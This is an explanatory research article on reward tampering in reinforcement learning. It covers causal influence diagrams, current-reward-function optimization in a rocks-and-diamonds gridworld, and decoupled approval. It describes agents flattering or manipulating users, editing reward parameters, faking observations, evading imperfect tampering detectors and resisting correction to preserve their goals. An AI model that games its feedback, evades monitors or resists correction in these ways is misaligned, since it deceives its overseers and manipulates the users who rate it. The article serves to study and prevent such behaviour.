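# Training agents so that tampering with their own feedback is not rewarded: current-reward-function optimization, decoupled approval and path-specific objectives

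## How an agent can influence its own feedback, and how a causal diagram shows it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring what it does and making highly scored behaviour more likely. The score comes from a source such as another program or a person. If the agent's actions can influence that source, the agent may get a higher score by doing so than by doing the task, and ordinary training will then reinforce the influence. Researchers call this reward tampering, and they have proposed training methods that avoid reinforcing it without having to detect it first. Current-reward-function optimization scores plans with the reward function in place when the agent chooses. Decoupled approval takes feedback on an action sampled separately from the one the agent carries out. Path-specific objectives count only the effects of an action that don't pass through a protected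 part of the world. Each method cuts a causal path between the agent's action and the quantity that training maximizes.

### States, actions and the policy-gradient update

In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the world is in some state at each time step and the agent takes an action. The next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness, and a reward function outputs a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a system that recommends posts, the state might include the user's history, the action is the post it shows, and the reward is a click.

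Actions have delayed consequences, so training usually scores an action by its return, which is the reward at that step plus all later rewards, discounted by how late they arrive. Each later reward is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. At $\gamma = 0$, only the reward at the action's own step counts, which researchers call myopic optimization.

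A neural-network policy has adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of training algorithms, change them after an action by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, d \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $d$ is the feedback for action $a$ in state $s$ (a return or, under myopic optimization, the feedback for that one step) and $\alpha$ is a small positive step size. The last factor is the direction in which the log-probability of that action rises fastest. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, so the action becomes more likely the next time the state comes up. Negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction, and larger feedback moves them further. In the worked example of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a return of +1 pushes the parameters toward the action the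 agent has just taken. The terms add up over an episode, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that a positive discounted total makes the whole trajectory more likely.

Even an action with mediocre feedback gets a push upward if that feedback is positive, but because the probabilities must sum to one, actions with higher feedback gain on average at the expense of the rest. Many implementations subtract a baseline from the feedback, which makes learning more stable and turns below-average results into negative numbers. The same rule is used to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, presents it with a learned reward model's score as the main part of the feedback.

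The formula includes feedback only as a number, with no term for how that number arose. A score of +1 therefore strengthens the preceding action by the same amount whether the agent received it for a useful answer or produced it by tampering with the sensor.

### What counts as reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate two quantities that the standard model treats as one: the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives, and the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers have in mind. Reward tampering is an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces the observed reward. That process includes the implemented reward function, the feedback that trains or updates it, and the function's inputs, so covering a camera can be tampering, just as rewriting code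 can.

Tampering differs from gaming, or reward hacking, in which the feedback process works as built but the agent exploits a badly written reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, trace the difference to two assumptions about feedback. Feedback is accurate if what the designer supplies represents what the designer really prefers, and it is secure if the agent cannot influence it on the way. They imagine an AI system that manages an economy and is rewarded for a mix of indicators. The system is gaming the reward if it sacrifices something people care about that the mix overlooks. If it changes survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment does not change, that is tampering, which even a flawless list of indicators would not have prevented. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, using "reward hacking" for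 exploiting loopholes in the reward function and "reward tampering" for manipulating the rewarding process.

This definition depends on what counts as "inappropriate". For the reward function, Everitt and colleagues define this through the designer's assumptions. The designer expects certain conditions to hold, for instance that nobody edits the code, and trusts the reward function only while they do. Tampering means causing one of those conditions to fail. The mathematics of a decision process therefore cannot identify tampering unless somebody specifies which part of the world is the reward function and which influences on it are legitimate. Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working, but they can measure the difference between the feedback the supervisor gave and the feedback the agent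 read.

A company that wants its automated personal assistant to be useful might have it regularly ask its user how satisfied they are, and train it to increase the expected rating. Better help raises the rating, but so does anything that makes the user easier to please. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, mention shifting users toward giving high ratings in general, or toward preferences that simple rules can describe. Kumar and colleagues add addictive games, which leave the user with wants that are easy to predict and therefore easy to meet. The assistant can learn such behaviour without a plan or any concept of manipulation, as long as it happens to try the behaviour during training and high ratings follow.

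### Three routes to reinforcement

The assistant's influence on its user can pay off by three routes, and training methods treat them very differently.

Suppose the assistant flatters the user just before the rating form opens, and the flattery raises the rating for that same message. The update multiplies the inflated rating by the gradient for the message, which makes flattery more likely. Shortening the horizon does not block this same-step route, because the inflated rating still counts in full at $\gamma = 0$.

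Suppose instead that the assistant recommends an addictive game on Monday, gets an ordinary rating for the suggestion, and then gets better ratings all week because the user has become easier to satisfy. The action has changed the feedback at later steps, and it receives credit for those ratings because its return includes them. Lowering $\gamma$ shrinks that credit, and setting $\gamma = 0$, which is called myopic optimization, removes it. But myopic optimization also ignores every honest long-term benefit, such as a reminder that saves the user trouble on Thursday. One remedy is for a supervisor to score each action with its long-term consequences already taken into account. This score is called approval.

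*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) trained agents on a gridworld key-and-door task with an intrinsic reward, a bonus added to the task's own reward, which an automated search had found. All 20 training runs solved the task, but only 4 of 20 did when the agents also had a free reset action that gave them an opportunity to tamper. These agents pressed reset a median of 46 to 48 times per completed episode, though the paper cautions that long, failing episodes accumulate presses anyway. The drop in successful runs is the firmer result because the paper had registered that test in advance.

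The third route is through later training. The assistant's conversations may become data for the next reward model, or the ratings it has shaped may decide which of several candidate models the company keeps. An ordinary policy-gradient update gives an action no credit for these effects. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its tutorial on policy optimization, gives the standard derivation. It treats the environment as independent of the policy's parameters, so the gradients of the environment's functions are zero. This leaves a sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions taken, weighted by the rewards that came with them, and that sum does not include the next round of training.

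Some other mechanism has to link the agent's influence on its feedback to the reward that follows later. This can be a planner that predicts changes to its own reward function, or an outer loop that selects between models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that adding such a loop could make a learner pursue influence that it did not pursue under plain gradient training. Agents that rewrite their own supporting software are a current example. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later iterations of these agents inherit the altered components.

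Whether an influence takes the later-step or the later-training route depends on how far ahead the return reaches, not on what the agent changed. If an agent edits its reward function at step 3 of a 100-step episode, the rewards that follow belong to the same return, so an ordinary update credits the edit when $\gamma$ is above zero. If the edit takes effect only after the episode has ended, the update doesn't credit it. We can call a chain a gradient route if it runs from an action through feedback to a parameter update, and so lets the action raise its own future probability. In ordinary training, same-step influence is always a gradient route, and later-step influence is one whenever the return includes later rewards.

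From here on, a training method has a "tampering incentive" if it makes tampering more likely. Uesato and colleagues check for this in the expected update, which is the average change a training step makes to the policy, and at convergence, when training has settled on a final policy.

### Causal influence diagrams

The update formula shows what one learning rule reinforces. Causal influence diagrams allow a more general analysis, which starts from the objective and examines what an optimal policy could gain by influencing a given part of the world. Each diagram is a graph whose arrows form no loops. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for utilities (the quantities it maximizes) and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one variable may causally affect another, while an arrow into a square shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

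Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use an example with three nodes. A recommender system chooses posts (square), the posts affect the user's opinion (circle), and both the posts and the opinion affect the number of clicks (diamond):

- posts → clicks
- posts → opinion → clicks

The designers are happy for the system to earn clicks along the direct arrow, by showing people what interests them. They don't want it to earn clicks by changing opinions. To say precisely when it has a reason to do so, the paper defines an instrumental control incentive, an incentive to influence a variable as a means to utility. Write $D$ for the posts, $O$ for the opinion and $U$ for the clicks. Let $U_{O_d}$ be the clicks that would result if the user saw the post the policy actually chose but held the opinion that some other post $d$ would have produced. There is an instrumental control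 incentive on $O$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{O_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

where both expectations are conditional on whatever the agent observed.

Suppose that political posts agitate users and apolitical posts leave them calm, and that agitated users click on 60 per cent of posts of either kind, while calm users click on 40 per cent. The optimal policy shows political posts and earns 0.6 clicks per view. If the user still saw the political post but had the calm opinion that an apolitical post would have left, clicks would fall to 0.4. The gain of 0.2 therefore comes entirely through the user's opinion, so the agent has an incentive to influence it. Now suppose instead that users click on 60 per cent of political posts and 40 per cent of apolitical ones, whatever their mood. The optimal policy still shows political posts, and users end up just as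 agitated. But giving them the calm opinion would leave clicks at 0.6, so the agent has no incentive to influence their opinion, and the agitation is a side effect.

The path criterion, which Everitt and colleagues prove for diagrams with a single decision, requires only the arrows, not the numbers needed to calculate such counterfactuals. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. The path is necessary because without a path from the decision to $X$, the decision cannot change $X$, and without a path from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ cannot change the utility. In either case the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show that whenever the path exists, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive.

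The qualification "some set of numbers" matters because an arrow means only that one variable *may* depend on another. Both versions of the story about agitated users therefore fit the same three-node diagram. A missing path rules the incentive out, but a path alone does not prove that the incentive exists. Everitt and colleagues state this rule for instrumental goals in their work on reward tampering.

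Even a finding that no incentive exists is only as reliable as the diagram, because an analyst who omits an arrow will miss any path that runs through it. Diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is, and they handle causal relations that change over time poorly. If a problem involves several decisions, the analyst must fix a policy for the later ones before analysing the first. In the assistant's case, a diagram that stops at this week's ratings will show the same-step and later-step tampering routes as paths from the action through the user's disposition to a rating. It will not show the later-training route unless it also includes the next reward function, or the choice between models, and a utility downstream of it.

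The criterion also suggests a fix. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences to make the predictions. The user's opinion still changes, but no arrow now leads from the changed opinion to the utility. The path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the recommender still has a reason to pick interesting posts. But if the model's training data already reflect opinions that earlier posts have shifted, the reward again depends on manipulated opinions. To avoid this, the paper suggests training the model to predict clicks on each post as if the system had offered that post alone.

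### Cutting the path or guarding it

The more familiar defences leave the path in place but try to stop the agent from using it. For example, designers can keep the reward computation on a machine the agent cannot access. This works well enough in simulated environments that Kumar and colleagues regard the feedback there as effectively beyond the agent's influence. It is harder when the feedback comes from a person the agent must talk to as part of its job, as the assistant must.

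Designers can also monitor for tampering and subtract a penalty whenever they detect it. Uesato and colleagues accept that a perfect detector should be enough. If the detector is imperfect, the reasoning from the update formula applies again: tampering that it misses keeps its whole bonus and incurs no penalty, so training strengthens the behaviour that escapes detection. This eventually happened with their own learned detector, which had looked excellent on an agent it had not seen before. They add that designers can also use a detector to decide whether to deploy a model, rejecting any model they catch tampering, but this fails too if the policy has learned to evade the detector during training.

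When the path from tampering to the objective is cut, even unnoticed tampering brings the agent no advantage under that objective. Training therefore does not reinforce it, and a more capable agent has no reason to look harder for a loophole. This is the main attraction of the approach, but it holds only if the assumptions behind the missing arrow are correct.

Removing the incentive to tamper also does not rule out tampering. An agent may still tamper by accident or as a by-product of its task, like the recommender that agitated its users but gained nothing from it. Krueger and colleagues see an advantage in only removing the incentive to change people's preferences, because a system with an incentive to preserve those preferences might interfere when somebody changes their mind after hearing a good argument. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent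 Incentives*, likewise distinguish having no intention to affect something from trying to hold it constant.

Farquhar and colleagues use a comparison from computer security to explain where the approach fits. Making a user type "Delete my_repo" before a deletion prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder, who will type the words, so the system is safe but not secure. Cutting the path suits reward processes of this kind, which deliberate manipulation would harm but ordinary side effects would not. If side effects can wreck the reward process, an agent with no incentive to tamper may still wreck it, and Farquhar and colleagues call it an open challenge to prove that a given system is robust to side effects. For that reason, Uesato and colleagues recommend combining the training method with a penalty. The penalty can discourage tampering that a detector catches, while the training method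 leaves the rest unrewarded.

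## The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld: scoring the future with the current reward function

An agent gains from changing its reward function only if the new version scores its later actions. Current-reward-function optimization prevents this by scoring every plan with the reward function the agent has when it chooses. Everitt and colleagues work through this on a grid small enough to check by hand. One complication, which the grid also shows, is that the agent's later actions will follow the new reward function after a change. A planner can either account for this or ignore it.

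### A grid with an editable reward function

The grid is five by five. The agent starts in the top row, with a wall on its right and a user tile directly below it. A diamond lies in the centre with a rock beside it, and a second rock lies at the right edge. The agent moves these objects by walking into them. Its intended task is to push the diamond, and no rocks, into a goal area in the top right corner.

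Two numbers, the reward parameters, determine what the objects are worth. At time step $t$ the agent observes the reward

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and each has its own tile at the left edge of the grid. Standing on a parameter's tile flips its sign. Standing on the user tile sets both parameters to the values the user intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Both start with the wrong sign, so at first the agent earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

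The designer assumes that the agent will pass the user and leave the parameter tiles alone, so walking around the user or flipping a parameter counts as tampering.

A standard agent maximizes the observed reward, whichever function produces it. Under the initial parameters it can earn at most 2 per step, by gathering both rocks. With both parameters at +1 it can earn 3, by gathering all three objects. The quickest way to set both parameters to +1 takes four steps. The agent walks down over the user tile, which corrects both parameters, and then on to the rock parameter's tile, which undoes half of the correction by flipping rocks back to +1.

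In the causal diagram, the first action $A_1$ can reach the next reward $R_2$ by two paths:

- $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, by moving objects and so changing the state
- $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, by changing the reward parameters

The user benefits only from the first path, but the standard objective counts both.

### Changing the objective

Suppose the agent is choosing at step $k$ of an episode that ends at step $m$. Current-reward-function optimization changes one index in what it maximizes:

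$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

On the left, each future state is scored by the reward function at that step, while on the right, the present function scores them all. The agent would still benefit if $\Theta_k$ were different, but $\Theta_k$ already has its value when the agent acts, so no action can change it. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as evaluating future states with a frozen reward function, which makes it closely related to their own path-specific objectives.

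Scoring the future with the current reward function reverses the ranking of the two plans. At the first step, rocks are worth +1 and diamonds −1. If the agent flipped the diamond parameter and gathered all three objects, it would observe a reward of 3 per step, but the same outcome is worth only 2 − 1 = 1 under the current function. Gathering just the two rocks and leaving the parameter unchanged is worth 2 under either objective, so the standard agent prefers to flip the parameter and the current-reward-function agent does not.

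The idea predates the gridworld. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite brings more utility than leaving the code unchanged. It may even replace its utility function if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward function tampering. In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modelled agents whose actions could alter the program that chooses their later actions.

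Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed observation-utility maximizers, which apply a utility function to their own history of observations instead of receiving reward as a number from outside. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that an advanced reinforcement learner keeps working against attempts to stop it from seizing its reward signal, but that observation-utility agents do not have this problem.

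*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a chess program that submits its moves through a text interface. A bug lets the program type a command that sets its own utility function to a constant 1. Typing the command is a perfect result under the new function but achieves nothing under the current one, which rewards legal moves and wins.

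### Considering the change or ignoring it

If the agent passes the user at step 2, it will choose its later actions using a different reward function. Its actions may then work against each other. For example, it could spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and the next several trying to clear them out. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, and distinguish agents that consider it when planning from agents that ignore it.

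An agent that considers the change predicts what its later self will do. If it steps on the user tile, its later self will gather the diamond and leave the rocks, which scores −1 under the current function. If it walks around the user, its later self will gather both rocks, which scores +2. The detour takes only two extra steps, so the agent avoids the user unless the episode is very short. It also leaves the parameter tiles alone, because flipping the diamond parameter would make its later self gather everything, which scores only +1.

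In the diagram, this incentive runs along $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, where the first reward function scores $R_3$. The reward parameters no longer affect the score directly, but they still affect it through the agent's next action. This is Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that a capable system will tend to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self shares them.

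An agent that ignores the change makes its plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions. It predicts that it will gather both rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user tile. It therefore takes the short path to the rocks, which crosses that tile. At the next step, its current reward function is now the corrected one, so it goes for the diamond.

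The table gives each agent's reward per step once it has gathered everything it has reason to gather. These numbers were calculated from the layout in the paper, not measured in an experiment.

| Agent | Final value of a diamond / a rock | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1 / +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Current reward function, considers the change | −1 / +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
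| Current reward function, ignores the change | +1 / −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

By the user's standard, the agent that considers the change does worse than the one that edits its reward function freely, because the first agent preserves whatever reward function it starts with, and here that function was wrong.

The ignoring agent also succeeds partly because of the layout. It has no incentive to avoid or seek correction, so if the user tile were moved to a far corner, the agent would gather rocks for the whole episode. If a parameter tile were on the shortest route, the agent would walk over it and flip the parameter by accident.

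In their 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues had treated such carelessness as a fault. They assumed an agent that can modify itself in any way at any time, and concluded that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that leaves itself unmodified. The 2016 proof covers all its optimal policies. This guarantee is more useful for safety because a designer can't choose which optimal policy the agent ends up with.

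By 2021, Everitt and colleagues treated the choice between the two agents as a trade-off. They recommend an agent that considers changes to its reward function if protecting the function from accidents matters most, and one that ignores such changes if the user must be able to change the function. The second seems the better default for a reward function that hasn't been tested much. The 2016 result is about preserving the agent's present goals, which is only good if those goals were right.

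Which kind of agent a designer gets may depend on an ordinary technical choice. Two standard algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, both move the estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, but they compute that value differently:

- SARSA uses $Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next.
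- Q-learning uses $\max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the value of the best next action by its current estimates, whether or not the agent takes it.

If a correction will change the agent's next action, SARSA's estimate will reflect the changed action, while Q-learning's will not. Drawing on two earlier analyses, Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA may naturally account for the change and that Q-learning may naturally ignore it, but they do not test this on the grid. Neither algorithm removes the tampering incentive by itself, because an ordinary learner of either kind still trains on the observed reward.

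### Three assumptions behind the missing arrows

Everitt and colleagues need up to three assumptions to rule out other reasons for influencing the reward function. They represent each assumption by leaving arrows out of the diagram.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it. For example, an agent that needs a trading partner's trust could gain by rewriting its reward function to look cooperative. This would be a gain even under its current reward function, because the partner's trust changes the states that follow.

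The reward function must also be uninformative about how the world will develop. Otherwise, an agent that considers changes to its reward function might edit the function just to learn something useful from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to do this, because it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that the reward it gives at a time step may depend on the state at that step but not on the reward function in force then. This condition would fail if the grid's first reward function also gave +5 whenever both parameters were +1. The current function would then itself reward flipping a parameter, so scoring the future with it would no longer help.

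The 2016 paper advises against deliberately breaking this assumption with a clause that punishes every self-modification. Some modifications are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the agent's code faster and leaves its behaviour almost unchanged, and it may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only those.

Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal that an agent considering the change may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The function counts as preserved if the actions that are optimal under the later function are also optimal under the first, so doubling all the rewards would still preserve it.

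For an agent that ignores the change, it is enough to assume that the reward function is private and state-based. No path then leads from the future reward parameters to the agent's score, so the agent has no instrumental goal to influence them. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will hold only partly in many settings, and present them as a checklist for judging each case.

### Building it from learned parts

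The design needs two things that a standard reinforcement learner lacks: a model that predicts the states a policy would lead to, and query access to the reward function, meaning the ability to compute the reward for a state that has not occurred. The agent can learn the predictive model from experience. The reward function may be a program or a reward model trained on human feedback, as long as the planner can run the current copy on predicted states.

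The version that ignores changes to the reward function can be written in a few lines. The agent predicts the future states under each candidate policy, adds up the rewards that the current reward function assigns to them, and takes the first action of the best policy. The version that considers the changes needs more computation, because it has to work backwards from the last time step and find the best action for every possible combination of state and reward function. On the grid, the two parameters allow only four reward functions, but a neural reward model has far too many possible versions to enumerate. Decoupled approval doesn't need such a planner, because it uses feedback on a separate action from the one the agent takes.

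Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tried current-reward-function optimization without a predictive model. In their gridworld, the agent can push words around to change which object earns reward, and the reward is initially for diamonds, as intended. Their agent learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds would end up in the goal area, and at each step it maximized the estimate for whichever object currently earned reward. A standard agent soon learned to tamper and collected more reward. The current-reward-function agent did not tamper and was much better at collecting diamonds. Learning separate estimates works here because only rocks or diamonds can earn reward. With a richer reward function, a designer would have to know in advance everything it might reward.

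Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning. Their method builds on algorithms that learn by sampling stored experiences from a buffer, and it treats each new experience as a proposed change to the agent. If the experience's reward differs noticeably from what a learned reward model predicted, the method trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both resulting policies with the agent's current reward model and value estimates. The experience enters the buffer only if including it does not lower the score, a rule roughly like Schmidhuber's except that it relies on a forecast rather than a proof.

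The guarantee depends on accurate scoring, and nothing ensures that the scoring error is small. Suppose every score is within $\epsilon$ of the policy's true return. The difference between two policies' scores is then within $2\epsilon$ of the true difference, so the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than that.

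In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a diamond earns +1 and a rock −1, but a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to +10. The agent first trains in a copy of the grid without the switch. Across ten runs, current-reward-function optimization performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learner used the switch to collect the inflated reward. The same held in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks.

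Opryshko and colleagues also ran a simpler comparison that is more informative about current-reward-function optimization itself. They froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent keep learning from it, without filtering out any experiences. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds.

The method failed badly in a grid where crossing a certain cell reduces the reward only while a supervisor is present, even though the designers always want the agent to avoid that cell. Nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model until its predicted return was far above anything achievable, while its real performance collapsed. Freezing a reward function removes the gain from changing it but doesn't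 make a flawed function any harder to exploit.

Scoring with a reward model that keeps learning has a different weakness. When the researchers compared the policy before and after each training step, instead of forecasting further ahead, the check did not reliably stop the behaviour. A policy changes only once the agent's value estimates have begun to favour the new behaviour, and by then the reward model used as the "current" reward function has learned to favour it too.

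The full method needs initial data free of tampering, and without such data it did no better than the ordinary learner. In the robot tasks, it also took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

The method forecasts how an update will change the agent, much like an agent that considers such changes itself, so it probably shares that agent's resistance to correction. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences. A check like theirs should tend to reject the user's correction in the original grid, where the first reward function is the wrong one, but they did not test that case.

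### Planning for corrections

An agent that ignores the change accepts a correction when it comes, but does nothing to prepare for one. It will push rocks into the goal area until the user tells it that rocks are bad. In the grid that Opryshko and colleagues built, nothing can move a rock out of the goal area, so a late correction cannot undo the damage.

An agent that plans for corrections without resisting them needs a different objective. Everitt and colleagues describe two, both designed so that the agent's actions cannot change which reward function it should expect to have later.

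In direct learning, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward function, which it never observes. It starts with a probability for each candidate function and treats the user's actions and statements as evidence. Dewey had proposed a form of this, called value learning, to avoid writing the utility function by hand. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gave a concrete version in which even the reward signal is only evidence about the true utility function.

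Suppose the agent on the original grid thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. If it never finds out which, every plan has an expected intended reward of zero, because whatever it gains in one case it loses in the other. If it visits the user first, it can expect 2 per step if the user wants rocks and 1 if the user wants diamonds, an average of 1.5. So it goes to the user as soon as possible. It would learn nothing about what the user wants by flipping a parameter, so it has no reason to do so.

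The calculation has to include what the agent will learn later. If the agent instead scores all plans with its best estimate from the evidence so far, that estimate stays at fifty-fifty and every plan scores zero, including a visit to the user. Everitt and colleagues point out that this shortcut turns the agent back into one that ignores the change.

Under versions of the three assumptions adapted to user data, the only instrumental goal a direct learner may have for the data is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but it could still lead the learner to interrogate people forcefully. Demski and Garrabrant similarly worry that an agent learning a utility function from people might drug them if that made its job easier. In their view, anything a designer marks as the true location of value becomes a target for hacking.

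The larger problem with direct learning is that someone has to specify how the evidence relates to the intended reward. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the intended reward. One option is to assume that users act more or less rationally toward their goals, but data the agent has tampered with may not fit that assumption. If the specification is wrong, the agent may judge a genuine correction uninformative and disregard it. A current-reward-function agent that ignores reward-function changes when planning avoids this failure because it adopts whatever function is now in place. Direct learning can also require a lot of computation.

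The second objective uses a counterfactual reward function. The designer chooses a safe policy that should have little influence on the user. The agent predicts what the reward function would have become under that policy, and uses the predicted function to score its real actions. On the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user tile works can predict that the parameters would then favour diamonds, so it gathers the diamond even if it has never been near the user in this episode. Editing the real parameters doesn't raise its score, because the score uses the hypothetical ones.

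This agent must learn how the reward function responds to events, but it does not need a theory of how users express their wishes. The same causal process must hold in both the real and the hypothetical world. The calculation again takes a lot of compute. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the agent breaks something and the user responds with a new rule, the agent may ignore that rule because nothing broke in the hypothetical world.

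Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle resembles this design. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but it may learn to give answers that influence the outcome it is predicting. The designers therefore hide some of its answers, chosen at random, from everyone and score the oracle only on those. Its best answer is then a prediction of what happens if nobody reads the prediction. The counterfactual reward function requires the agent to calculate what would happen without its influence, whereas the oracle's designers create that situation by hiding the answer. The drawbacks are that they can't use the hidden answers and can only ask questions whose answers they can check later.

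Everitt and colleagues also propose a combination in which the agent can learn about the intended reward by either method while ignoring possible changes to the learning process itself. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to prevent this. The agent then behaves like a plain current-reward-function agent that ignores the change.

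### Faked observations

All these designs protect the reward function but not its inputs. A self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. Scoring the future with the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because that function also gives reward for the false position.

Everitt and colleagues model such tampering on another rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the agent and the reward function see only four tiles, above and to the right of the agent. One special tile adds a fake diamond to this view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The agent earns the most reward by filling the view with four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. If the agent also navigates by this view, it has some reason to keep it clear, but that reason disappears if the reward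 function has its own camera.

One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, so that it can depend on how the agent obtained its view of four diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. Their proof uses a function that rewards the agent only while its history matches that policy. On this grid, the function would reward one step up, one step to the right and then standing still. But as they acknowledge, anyone who could write that function could program the policy directly. A useful history-based function would reward success by routes that the designer had not thought of, and the proof doesn't show how to write one.

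Hibbard's alternative is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. An agent that plans ahead keeps some internal summary of how the world probably is, and uses it to predict what it will observe next. If the agent tapes a picture over the lens, its view changes, but it can still predict what it would see with the lens clear. It still believes the diamond is outside the goal area, so a reward function applied to that belief gives no reward.

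The way a predictive model encodes beliefs can change. It might encode 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that considers such changes may therefore have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, even against ordinary further training. If the agent ignores them, it has no incentive to influence the model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

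Belief-based rewards also work only if someone can read the agent's beliefs correctly, since an agent can game a reward function based on a wrong reading. And the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done, or nothing will make the beliefs track it.

Opryshko and colleagues ran into this problem in one of their gridworlds, where the agent waters tomatoes and can step into a bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato. Their check stopped the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the researchers supplied a forecasting model that tracked the real tomatoes instead of their appearance.

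## Decoupled approval in a two-action example: why the policy gradient ignores tampering

A current-reward-function planner needs a reward function it can query, and this is a problem when the reward is a person's rating. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah describes an assistant that occasionally asks its user for a satisfaction rating, writes it to a file, and trains on the file. An ordinary agent can increase its reward by rewriting the file to show perfect satisfaction. To score that plan with the current reward function, the assistant would have to ask the user about it first, and no user can approve every action in advance.

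Decoupled approval, the method of Uesato and colleagues, lets the agent act without waiting for an answer. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, the taken action, and asks the supervisor to score the other, the query action. Training then applies the score only to the query action. If the taken action tampers with the score, the query action receives the inflated score. Because the two actions are drawn independently, tampering does not make the query action any more likely to be the tampering action.

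### Approval direction and decoupled learning

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a supervisor would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The supervisor judges one action at a time and never has to write down a goal that stays safe however cleverly the agent pursues it. But the agent can't use a good idea unless the supervisor can see that it is good. In a more concrete version from 2016, the agent carries out most of its actions without review. Occasionally it sends a human operator a description of an action instead of carrying it out, and it learns only from the scores for these descriptions. Because the described actions aren't carried out, they can't rewrite the file that holds their scores.

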